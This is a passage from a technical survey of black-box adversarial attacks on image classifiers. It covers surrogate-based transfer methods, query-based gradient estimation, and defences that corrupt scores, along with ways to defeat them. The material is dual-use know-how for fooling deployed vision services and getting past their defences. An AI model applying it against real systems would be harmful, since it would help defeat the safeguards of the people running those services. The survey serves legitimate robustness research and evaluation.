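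Transfer rates depend heavily on the pair of models, so the 2.8% is not a general rate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked a Wide ResNet-50 using PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. With the same budget of 4/255, 58% of the images also fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. The momentum probably helped, but these two networks are also closely related, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked targets with quite different designs.

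The choice of surrogate matters even when the target stays the same. In a further test by Wang and colleagues at 16/255, plain PGD fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when run on an adversarially trained Swin-B, but only 6.2% of the time when run on the ResNet-50. They caution that with rates as high as 78.5%, a large budget can damage an image enough to confuse any classifier, even if the models share no weakness. The budget can't be the whole explanation, since it was the same for both surrogates. The direction of the change also matters, although changes that fool an adversarially trained model may do more visible damage to the image.

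### GFCS: testing each step on the target

With queries, the attacker can again use the real forward pass. The three attacks in this part date from 2020 to 2022, and their main tests used convolutional networks that were already standard then, so their query counts are not a guide to current models.

GFCS stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". One round works as follows:

1. Query the target and note its top two classes.
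2. Pick a surrogate at random and compute the gradient of the difference between those two class scores. Scale it to length 1.
3. Move the image a fixed distance along this direction, bring it back within the budget if necessary, and query the target. If the margin loss rises, keep the new image. Otherwise try the same distance the opposite way.
4. If neither works, try the next surrogate. When none remain, give every class a random weight between −1 and 1, take the gradient of the weighted sum of a surrogate's scores, and test that direction in the same way. Repeat with new weights until a step succeeds, then return to step 1.

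The fallback in step 4 also uses the surrogate's Jacobian, but multiplies it by a random vector instead of the target's loss derivative. Every direction it produces lies in the coimage, the space of input directions that affect the surrogate's scores. For Inception-v3, this cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to at most 1,000.

GFCS tests both directions, so a reversed gradient requires one extra query but doesn't move the attack the wrong way. A useless gradient uses two queries and leaves the image unchanged.

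Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per target, with a limit of 10,000 queries each. Their main surrogate was a ResNet-152, and they counted any wrong label as a success. The last two columns give the success rate without the random fallback.

| Target | Median queries | Success rate | No fallback, one surrogate | No fallback, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
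| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% | 80.2% |

Lord and colleagues conclude that transfer between networks usually succeeds and needs only occasional help. Their figures support this better for ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the surrogate, than for Inception-v3, where a single surrogate's loss gradients were enough for only 38% of images. Using a more varied set of four surrogates raised that share substantially and halved the median number of queries for Inception-v3 to 9. When an image needed the fallback, the random directions typically used about ten times as many queries as the loss gradients.

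The low query count is partly due to long steps. Used on its own, the fallback, an existing attack called SimBA-ODS, needed a median of 117 queries against VGG-16 with its default step length and 15 with a step ten times as long. GFCS reduced the median further, to 6. The ablation removes the fallback but keeps the target's ranking of the classes, so it doesn't measure how much the mixed gradient improves on the surrogate's whole gradient.

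GFCS also had a generous budget. The overall length of the change could be up to √(0.001D), where D is the number of input values, which allows an average change of about 8 levels out of 255. Changing every value by the full 4/255 would use half that length. GFCS's near-perfect success should not be compared directly with the 2.8% in the 2026 preprint, because GFCS had this larger budget, could query the target, and was tested with only convolutional networks as surrogate and targets.

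### BASES: reweighting several surrogates

GFCS uses queries to correct individual steps. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, run the entire PGD attack offline and use queries to choose which surrogates it should follow. Their method, BASES, gives each of N surrogates a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and runs PGD on the weighted sum of their losses. The gradient at each step is

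$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, J_{S_i}(x)^{\top} v_{S_i}$$

The attack starts with equal weights on the surrogates and queries the target with the resulting adversarial image. If the image fails, the attacker makes two copies of the weights, raising one surrogate's weight slightly in the first and lowering it by the same amount in the second. The attacker then rescales both sets of weights and makes a new adversarial image from each. After querying the target once with each image, the attacker keeps the weights that gave the lower target loss, which this attack minimises, and moves on to the next surrogate.

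If the target resembles one surrogate more than the others, images made with a higher weight on that surrogate will tend to score better. The search therefore shifts weight towards it, which brings the combined gradient closer to the target's. The search has only one dimension per surrogate, typically 10 or 20 in total, so it needs few queries.

With 20 surrogates, BASES produced a chosen wrong label for more than 90% of images after an average of 3 queries. When any wrong label was acceptable, it succeeded more than 99% of the time with 1 to 2 queries. Cai and colleagues tested it on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. They also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service and succeeded on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries.

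These averages show that much of the success comes from the ensemble, while the search succeeds on images where the ensemble alone fails. The first query uses equal weights, so it is a plain transfer attack from the ensemble, and each update adds two more queries. An average of 3 queries therefore corresponds to one update, and an average below 2 means that some images, probably most, succeeded before any update.

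Strong transfer also explains how the method can work on a target that returns only labels, where the attacker can't compare two failed images. Cai and colleagues report success rates of more than 90% when the target must output a chosen label and almost 100% when any wrong label counts, again with about 3 queries or fewer.

A smaller perturbation budget lowers these rates. When Djilani and colleagues ran BASES with ten surrogates against an ordinary ResNet-50, it succeeded on 99.6% of images at 16/255 and 81% at 4/255.

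### LeBA: training the surrogate on the target's slopes

An attacker can also use the target's answers to change the surrogate itself. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduces LeBA, an attack that alternates between two methods. The first runs a ten-step transfer attack on the surrogate, starting from the current image. The second changes a small, smooth-edged spot, chosen more often where the surrogate's gradient is large, and tests both adding and subtracting the change on the target. LeBA keeps a new image only if it brings the target closer to an error.

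Each spot test yields two nearby images and the target's probability for the true class on both. LeBA collects 24 of these records and then trains the surrogate on them with two losses. Write Δ for the change to the image, P and P′ for the target's probabilities before and after it, S_y for the surrogate's probability for the true class, and g_S for the gradient of its logarithm. For one record, the losses are

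$$\ell_{\text{forward}} = (S_y - P)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{backward}} = \big(g_S\cdot\Delta - \gamma(\log P' - \log P)\big)^2$$

The forward loss trains the surrogate to match the target's output. The backward loss trains the surrogate's slope to match the slope measured from the two queries, with γ correcting for a difference in scale. For example, if a change lowers the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.45, the logarithm falls by about 0.105. If γ is 1 and the surrogate's gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, the backward loss corrects the surrogate. Computing that correction requires differentiating the surrogate's gradient with respect to its weights, which modern software can do.

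Phan and colleagues constrained the slope of their substitute for the camera indirectly, by training it on nearby images, while LeBA includes the slope directly in the loss. Yang and colleagues found that both of LeBA's losses reduced the number of queries and that the backward loss helped more.

Lord and colleagues later reran LeBA on their own images, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. It needed a median of 8 queries against VGG-16, with a 100% success rate, and 27 against Inception-v3, with a 99.5% success rate. Without retraining the surrogate, it needed 30 and 59, respectively. The two versions otherwise run the same procedure, so the difference comes from the retraining. LeBA's code crashed on the ResNet-50.

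Those medians exclude the queries LeBA made on 1,000 other images, which it attacked first to train its surrogate. An attacker with thousands of images can spread those extra queries over all of them, so the omission matters most for someone attacking a single image.

Chen, Huang and colleagues' QueryNet attack starts with untrained surrogates, which learn only from the target's outputs. Several surrogates each make a candidate image, then all of them predict which candidate is most likely to succeed, and the attacker sends only that one. On a CIFAR-10 network, QueryNet needed an average of 9.5 queries, compared with 70 for an attack that uses no surrogate. As with LeBA, the savings depend on attacking many images together, in this case thousands.

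### Altering the surrogate's own backward pass

An attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradient but wants the target's. Changing the surrogate's backward pass can bring its gradient closer to the target's.

*Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023) traced part of the problem to two common layers. A ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so with a two-by-two window, three-quarters of its derivatives are zero. Both layers therefore delete part of the gradient on its way back to the image.

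They tested the idea on a ResNet-50 by changing the number of zeros. Deleting more of the gradient at random reduced transfer to nine other networks. Replacing random ReLU zeros with ones improved transfer, and replacing all of them, which is the same as using the straight-through estimator for the ReLU, worked best. For max-pooling, transfer peaked when they replaced about 30% of the zeros and then declined, but it stayed above the result with the exact derivative.

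Their method, the Backward Propagation Attack, leaves the forward pass alone and substitutes smoother derivatives. For a ReLU with input z it uses the derivative of a similar smooth function called SiLU:

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This gives 0.93 at z = 1, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.07 at z = −1, where the true derivative is 1 at the first point and 0 at the last. For max-pooling, every value in the window receives a share of the derivative, with larger values getting larger shares:

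$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_k e^{t z_k}}$$

With t = 1, a window containing 2.3, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.7 gives shares of 0.44, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.09. The exact derivative is 1 for the first value and 0 for the rest.

Although the paper presents it as a transfer method, this is BPDA applied inside the surrogate, to layers that already have a derivative.

The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly. Averaged over the nine targets, plain PGD on the ResNet-50 transferred 17.6% of the time, and PGD with the altered derivatives transferred 37.1% of the time. LinBP, an older method that sets every ReLU derivative to 1 and rescales parts of the network, reached 29.3%. The advantage over LinBP shrank when both methods were combined with SSA, an attack that also transforms the input. The altered derivatives then reached 46.5% and LinBP 44.2%.

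Wang, Tong and He attribute the gain to keeping information that would otherwise be deleted. Another plausible explanation is that the exact pattern of zeros depends on details of the surrogate's weights that the target doesn't share. A neuron with an input of −0.1 in the surrogate might well have a counterpart with an input of +0.1 in the target. The exact derivative gives the surrogate's neuron zero weight, while the smooth one gives it nearly half weight, which is a better guess for a network the attacker can't see. Under either explanation, the altered gradient is more useful against the target even though it is less accurate for the surrogate, so an attack on the ResNet-50 itself doesn't need the change.

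### Targets trained to resist attack

Most of the high success rates above are for ordinary classifiers. Djilani and colleagues tested fourteen black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, with a budget of 4/255. BASES succeeded 81% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 2.8% against an adversarially trained one and 1.3% against Swin-L, a large transformer and the most robust single model in the study.

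Adversarial examples existed for many of these images, but attacks using the surrogates' gradients mostly failed to find them. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that relies mainly on the target's own gradients, succeeded on 44% of images for the same ResNet-50 and 26% for Swin-L. Square, which uses no surrogate and tests random square-shaped changes on the target, succeeded on 16% and 8.7% with at most 1,000 queries, better than any surrogate-based attack.

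The surrogates in those tests had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, the results depended on the target. GHOST, in the table below, is a transfer attack that randomly changes the surrogate's skip connections, which carry a signal past some of its layers.

| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates added or substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
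| GHOST | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| GHOST | Robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| BASES | Robust Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

To see why, they computed the loss gradients of each surrogate and target on 1,000 images and averaged the cosine between them. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures and sizes differed greatly. This agrees with the first-order analysis, in which the gain from a step is proportional to that cosine.

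With the robust surrogates, BASES reached about half of AutoAttack's success rate on Swin-L. This case favoured the attacker because one of the surrogates was a smaller Swin model from the same research group, trained by the same method as the target. Across all attacks and robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of about 6 percentage points.

One defence in the study combines a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models ranked much lower. PGD with momentum, for example, succeeded on 2.0% of images against the combination and 1.7% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary model is the cause, because its gradients probably resemble those of ordinary surrogates. The rates are all so low that the difference matters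 little in practice.

In their 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues also found that training matters more than architecture here. When they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 and passed the images to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, only 0.4% succeeded. In the other direction, 5.6% did. They also compared gradients after reducing each pixel's derivative to positive, negative or negligible. The cosine similarity between the resulting maps was near zero for two ordinary classifiers and consistently positive for two robust ones.

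Transfer between robust classifiers still averaged only 5.8% with PGD. But PGD applied directly to these models succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images, so there were fewer successful attacks to transfer. The best pair was Swin-B to ViT-B, at 13.6%, about a third of the 42% that PGD achieved using ViT-B's own gradient. OPS, the specialised method that transferred five times as often as PGD between ordinary classifiers, averaged 5.9% between robust ones.

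## Measuring the missing derivative with queries

A surrogate's derivative is only a guess at the target's. An attacker who receives scores from the target can measure the derivative instead, by changing the image slightly and recording how much the loss changes. This works even if no available model resembles the target. But each measurement gives the derivative along only one direction, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 independent directions.

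### One pixel at a time

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small step μ and divides the change in the loss by μ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\mu e_i)-L(x)}{\mu} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\mu e_i)-L(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu}$$

Here eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The second, two-sided version needs more queries but is more accurate on a smooth function, because the effect of curvature cancels. For the function x² at x = 3, where the slope is 6, a step of 0.1 gives 6.1 with the one-sided formula and exactly 6 with the two-sided one.

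For an image with d values, the one-sided formula needs d + 1 queries and the two-sided formula needs 2d. If the target returns all its class scores, the same queries give the whole Jacobian, because each one shows how a single pixel value affects every score.

The attacker can't make the step arbitrarily small. A service that rounds its probabilities to four decimal places hides most changes below 0.0001. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so the smallest possible step on a 0-to-1 scale is about 0.004.

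### Random directions

Most query attacks that estimate a gradient change all the pixels at once, along random directions. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, give the usual formula. In the notation used here,

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{b=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\mu u_b)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_b$$

where each u is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The fraction is approximately G·u, the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u and averaging over many draws gives the true gradient G, apart from the small error caused by the finite step.

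The accuracy is easiest to work out if the q directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along each one exactly and adds up the results:

$$\hat G = \sum_{b=1}^{q} (G\cdot u_b)\,u_b$$

This is the part of G that lies within the measured directions. Its cosine with G is therefore its length divided by the length of G, and

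$$\cos^2\theta = \sum_{b=1}^{q}\left(\frac{G\cdot u_b}{\|G\|}\right)^2$$

If q equals d, the directions cover the whole space and the d terms add up to 1. No random direction is special, so each term has the same expected value, which must be 1/d. With q directions, the expected squared cosine is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{q}{d}$$

For a 224×224 colour image, this gives:

| Cosine with the true gradient | Directions needed |
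|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 |
| 0.3 | 13,548 |
| 0.5 | 37,632 |
| 1 | 150,528 |

The one-sided formula needs one query per direction plus one for the unchanged image, and the two-sided formula needs twice as many queries as directions. If the attacker draws the directions independently, without making them perpendicular, the squared cosine is about q/(q + d). The difference from using perpendicular directions is negligible when q is small, but with q = d the cosine is only about 0.71.

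### What a surrogate saves

If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's, using it saves the attacker the roughly 1,500 queries otherwise needed to estimate an equally good direction. Over a 20-step attack, that adds up to about 30,000 queries.

The saving can be smaller because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, which lets an attacker restrict the search to coarse patterns. If a share ρ of the gradient's squared length lies within m dimensions, searching q directions within those dimensions gives an expected squared cosine of ρq/m. For example, if half of the squared length lies in patterns that a 32×32 colour image can represent, m is 3,072 and the attacker needs only about 61 directions for a cosine of 0.1.

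Second, the error in a random estimate is mostly noise, which averages out over many steps, while a surrogate's error is mostly bias. If the gradient barely changes, ten steps with 150 new random directions each are enough to match a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient.

### EigenBA: measuring only the unknown part

The attacker can combine the two methods by taking one factor of the chain rule from a surrogate and measuring the other. EigenBA, the attack in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, keeps the surrogate's early layers, which turn the image into a shorter list of features z = r(x), and discards its final classifier. It assumes that some unknown function t turns the same features into the target's probability for the true class. The gradient of that probability is then

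$$\nabla_x F_y = J_r(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z t$$

The attacker computes the first factor exactly and has to measure only the second, which has one entry per feature. A ResNet-18, the surrogate in the paper's tests, has 512 features in its last layer before the classifier, compared with 150,528 values in the image.

EigenBA also uses the known Jacobian to choose which directions to measure. Small image changes of the same size can move the features by very different amounts. If a change of length 0.1 in one direction moves the features by 0.3, and a change of the same length in another direction moves them by 0.05, the first is likely to have a much larger effect on the target's output. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, ranks directions by how far they move the features. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of measurements, the top-ranked directions are the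 best choice if the attacker knows nothing about which way the unknown derivative points.

The attacker subtracts a small step along the top-ranked direction and queries the target, without using separate queries to estimate the derivative. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries adding the step, keeps it if that helps, and moves to the next direction. After K directions, the attacker recomputes the Jacobian at the new image.

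The table compares EigenBA with two other attacks from the paper, using 1,000 images per test. SimBA-DCT uses no surrogate and tries adding or subtracting wave-like patterns in the same way. Trans-FGM uses the same surrogate as EigenBA but picks features at random. The query averages include failed attacks, which stopped at 10,000 queries on ImageNet and 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Attack | Mean queries | Success rate | Mean length of change |
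|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | SimBA-DCT | 1,056 | 98.8% | 3.08 |
| | Trans-FGM | 843 | 98.2% | 3.65 |
| | EigenBA | 518 | 98.6% | 3.62 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | SimBA-DCT | 5,437 | 81.3% | 6.61 |
| | Trans-FGM | 5,867 | 64.2% | 8.20 |
| | EigenBA | 4,140 | 80.6% | 7.93 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | SimBA-DCT | 440 | 99.8% | 0.575 |
| | Trans-FGM | 135 | 99.7% | 0.524 |
| | EigenBA | 99 | 99.8% | 0.472 |

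These results date from 2020 and concern ResNet targets. On ImageNet, EigenBA made larger perturbations than SimBA-DCT, which may partly explain why it needed fewer queries. The CIFAR-10 comparison is cleaner because EigenBA used both fewer queries and smaller perturbations. It's also more surprising, because the surrogate's Jacobian was useful even though the surrogate had been trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

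In another test, the researchers started with a surrogate that was an exact copy of the CIFAR-10 target, then set a random share of the surrogate's weights to zero. The accuracy column shows how well the damaged surrogate's features still worked with a newly trained final layer.

| Weights kept | Accuracy using its features | Mean queries | Mean length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 88 | 0.453 |
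| 80% | 78% | 130 | 0.459 |
| 70% | 69% | 195 | 0.560 |
| 60% | 35% | 382 | 0.760 |
| 50% | 28% | 700 | 0.951 |

The paper puts the break-even point with SimBA-DCT at around 60%, but at that point EigenBA's changes were about a third longer than SimBA-DCT's, so the real break-even point is probably nearer 70%. Even with the exact copy, EigenBA needed 88 queries because it treats the final layer as unknown, whereas a white-box attack would have needed none.

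### P-RGF: weighing a surrogate against measurements

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) combines a whole gradient from the surrogate with measurements of the target. Mahmood and Rathbun date it to June 2019. It is both a score-based attack, as they list it, and an attack that uses a surrogate, as *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* classifies it.

A simplified version shows what the combination can gain. Let w be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and c its cosine with the true gradient. The attacker measures the target's slope along w and along q random directions perpendicular to w, then adds the results as before. The expected squared cosine is

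$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\frac{q}{d-1}$$

For c = 0.1 and a 224×224 image, 50 random directions raise the cosine only from 0.100 to 0.102. With a much worse surrogate (c = 0.01), the same 50 directions double the cosine to 0.02. As a rule of thumb, the measurements contribute as much as the surrogate once q reaches c²d.

Measuring the slope along w also protects the attacker against a bad surrogate. If w is useless, the measured slope is close to zero, so w contributes little to the sum. If w points the wrong way, the slope is negative, which reverses w's direction in the sum.

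P-RGF goes further by estimating the surrogate's agreement with the target and using it to decide how far to tilt its random probes towards the surrogate's gradient. The attacker doesn't know c, but can estimate it from the slope along w and the length of the true gradient. A few random directions are enough for the length:

$$\|G\|^2 \approx \frac{d}{q}\sum_{b=1}^{q}(G\cdot u_b)^2$$

With only ten directions, the estimated length of the gradient is typically off by about 20%, even though ten directions give almost no information about where the gradient points.

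### Why two comparisons with exact gradients disagree

Two papers replaced exact derivatives with measured ones and reached different conclusions about the drawbacks. *Adversarial Ink* measured the full Jacobian using one-sided finite differences with a step of 0.001. Its attacks on handwritten digits use the Jacobian to predict the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, apply a fraction of that change, and repeat about 30 times. Exact and measured Jacobians gave "essentially identical" results on both a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a small convolutional network.

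Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a different task in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*. Auditors sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular image, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Someone can fake a positive result by slightly altering an image to raise the model's confidence. Gao and colleagues detected these fakes by their loss gradients, which tend to be shorter than those of real training images.

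The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random fake and a random real training image in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.911 with exact gradients to about 0.82 with a two-sided gradient estimate from 100 random directions.

The papers differ most clearly in how many dimensions they measured. The digit images have 784 pixels, and *Adversarial Ink* measured along every one, so q/d was 1 and the only error came from the finite step. This takes 785 queries per Jacobian, or about 23,500 for 30 repetitions. Gao and colleagues measured 100 of 3,072 dimensions, using 200 queries per image, which gives an expected cosine of about 0.18. The attack in *Adversarial Ink* could also correct small errors at the next repetition and checked the final image on the real network, whereas a detector has to rank each image from a single estimate.

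The detector uses only the gradient's length, so the low cosine doesn't explain the fall in AUC. Random sampling with 100 directions should cause an error of about 7% in the length. Among images where the model's confidence was between 0.95 and 0.98, the average length was 0.93 for real training images and 0.58 for fakes. Given that gap, a 7% error seems too small to explain the whole fall.

Numerical rounding may contribute. The probes had a total length of 0.001, so if the gradient has length 0.01, a typical probe changes the score by about 0.0000002. That is only about three times the gap between standard single-precision numbers just below 1, which is 0.00000006. A commercial service that rounds its scores would hide such a change, and the 0.001 step in *Adversarial Ink* would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file. So neither result shows that measurement would work as well on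 a real service.

### Defences that corrupt the measurement

These estimates rely on small score differences, which a defender can obscure, for example by adding fresh random noise to every input before classification. Suppose a probe changes a score by 0.0005, and the noise makes each score vary by about 0.01. An ordinary user will hardly notice, but the difference between two noisy scores varies by about 0.014, or 28 times the change the attacker wants to measure. The attacker would have to repeat both queries 800 times and average the results to make the noise as small as the signal.

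A larger step often works better. Making the step ten times as long raises the signal to 0.005, so eight repetitions are enough. It also increases the error from curvature, but the two-sided formula reduces this error.

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) instead corrupt the scores by multiplying all the raw class scores by one random positive number, drawn afresh for each query. If the true class leads the runner-up by 2.0 and a good probe cuts the lead to 1.9, multipliers of 3 and 8 change those leads to 6.0 and 15.2, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the probe increased the lead. The scaling preserves the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

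The table gives success rates for attacks on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. NES averages random-direction estimates, Bandits is the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and SignHunter is that of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Scores × 0.5–10 | Scores × 0.5–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
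| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Square | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |

This level of input noise lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Scaling does not lower accuracy, but it makes the reported confidence less reliable. On a CIFAR-10 network, multipliers between 0.5 and 10 raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7% to 4.0%.

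NES withstood input noise best, probably because it used 60 samples for each step. Under the widest scaling, Square's successful attacks took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 without a defence, so it seems to have succeeded almost at once or not at all. Square keeps a change only if the loss improves on the best value so far, so one query with a very small multiplier can produce a misleadingly good value that later changes can't beat.

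Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers, which is EOT applied to scores. On CIFAR-10, averaging 25 answers raised Square's success rate against weaker input noise from 90% to 97%. The rate against scaling by 0.5 to 10 rose from 60% to 62% with 25 answers and to 74% with 100.

Averaging is a poor answer to scaling. Multipliers between 0.5 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 52% of their mean, so an average of 100 answers still varies by about 5%. A single probe may change the true class's lead by only 1%. An evaluator can instead choose a loss that the multiplier doesn't affect. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the raw scores of the top three classes,

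$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Dividing the top score's lead over the second by its lead over the third gives 0.5 for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and also for 20, 12 and 4. The ratio reaches zero when the top two scores are equal, so an attacker can try to lower it. It can also fall because the third score drops, so comparing the lead over the second score with the spread of all the scores may work better. If the system returns probabilities, the differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless multiplying the scores by a large number has rounded the probabilities to 1 and 0.

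Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about the defence and receives the scaled raw scores, which is all this loss requires, but they do not report testing such an attacker. Their success rates probably understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

Scaling also has little effect on attacks that need only the order of the classes, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge for label-only attacks. GFCS would still get the right two classes to differentiate on its surrogate, but it could no longer reliably check whether a step had helped.

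Dashtbani and colleagues also broke an older defence that corrupts scores without randomness. The defence adjusts the scores so that the loss appears to rise and fall like a sine wave while the true loss falls steadily, which traps an attack in the first dip. Their version of Square reverses its search direction after ten consecutive failures to escape the dip. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, and the average number of queries in a successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

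### Query attacks in 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) compared three attacks that use scores but no surrogate trained in advance. SimBA and Square, both from 2019, do not estimate a gradient.

The RIBA attack trains a tiny network from scratch for each image. The network predicts how close a given change to the image will bring the target to an error, and RIBA follows the network's gradient to improve the next attempt. It makes 120 of these updates between queries. The network is in effect a differentiable stand-in for the target around a single image, while the real target still runs forward at every query. For ImageNet, RIBA designs the change at 32×32 pixels and enlarges it, which cuts the search to 3,072 dimensions.

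The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, any wrong label counted, and the query figures cover successful attacks only.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
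| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square, now almost seven years old, remains competitive. Krone and colleagues emphasise RIBA's lower median query count on the ViT-B/16 transformer, and suggest that Square's starting pattern of vertical stripes suits convolutional networks better. But RIBA's mean on the same model is about 50% higher than Square's, so it must have used far more queries on some images. On Inception-v3, RIBA needed fewer queries for the hard images, averaging 2,069 on the most difficult 5%, compared with 2,779 for Square.

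These counts look far better than EigenBA's, but the perturbation budgets differ. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 0.05 gives a total length of about 19, while EigenBA's successful changes averaged 3.6. The comparison also leaves out surrogate attacks, so it doesn't show whether a surrogate would still save queries. GFCS needed a median of 18 queries on Inception-v3 with a smaller perturbation budget, compared with 31 for Square in this comparison.

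Krone and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 images, using an average of 1,117 queries per success. PGD with the network's exact gradients and up to 10,000 steps also fooled it on 18. With so few images, either rate could easily be off by several percentage points.

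## Approximate and exact gradients compared on the same defences

Researchers measure how much a stand-in reduces an attack's success by attacking the same defence twice, once with the stand-in's derivative and once with the exact one. Computing the exact derivative requires full access to the defence, so most of the evidence comes from white-box tests. An attacker facing a hidden stage can use the results as a rough guide to how much success they would lose by using a stand-in.

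### Random input transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, puts each image through a random series of operations, such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression, before classifying it. Some of these operations have no usable derivative. Raff and colleagues, who designed BaRT, trained a small neural network to imitate each operation and used these networks on the backward pass of a BPDA attack. They reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

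*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* repeats this test with other gradients. The team rebuilt BaRT, whose code and weights weren't public, and trained a ResNet-50 on transformed images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The defence draws ten operations at a time and applies them in random order with random strengths. Every attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255 on the same 1,000 images.

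| Derivative used | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, learned elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Full BaRT kept half as much accuracy against attacks that used exact derivatives wherever they exist as it did against attacks that used the learned stand-ins. In the differentiable version, the exact gradient cut accuracy by 61 points. The identity approximation, which needs no training, cut it by 46 points, about three-quarters as much, and the learned stand-ins cut it by 22, little more than a third as much.

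The "exact" gradients for JPEG compression and colour reduction are exact only for versions with smoothed rounding, which the team ran on both the forward and backward passes, not for the real operations.

### Why similar outputs gave poor derivatives

The learned stand-ins could have got the effect of the entire adversarial change wrong. Each had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which on a 0-to-1 scale allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The attacker could change each pixel by only 16 levels.

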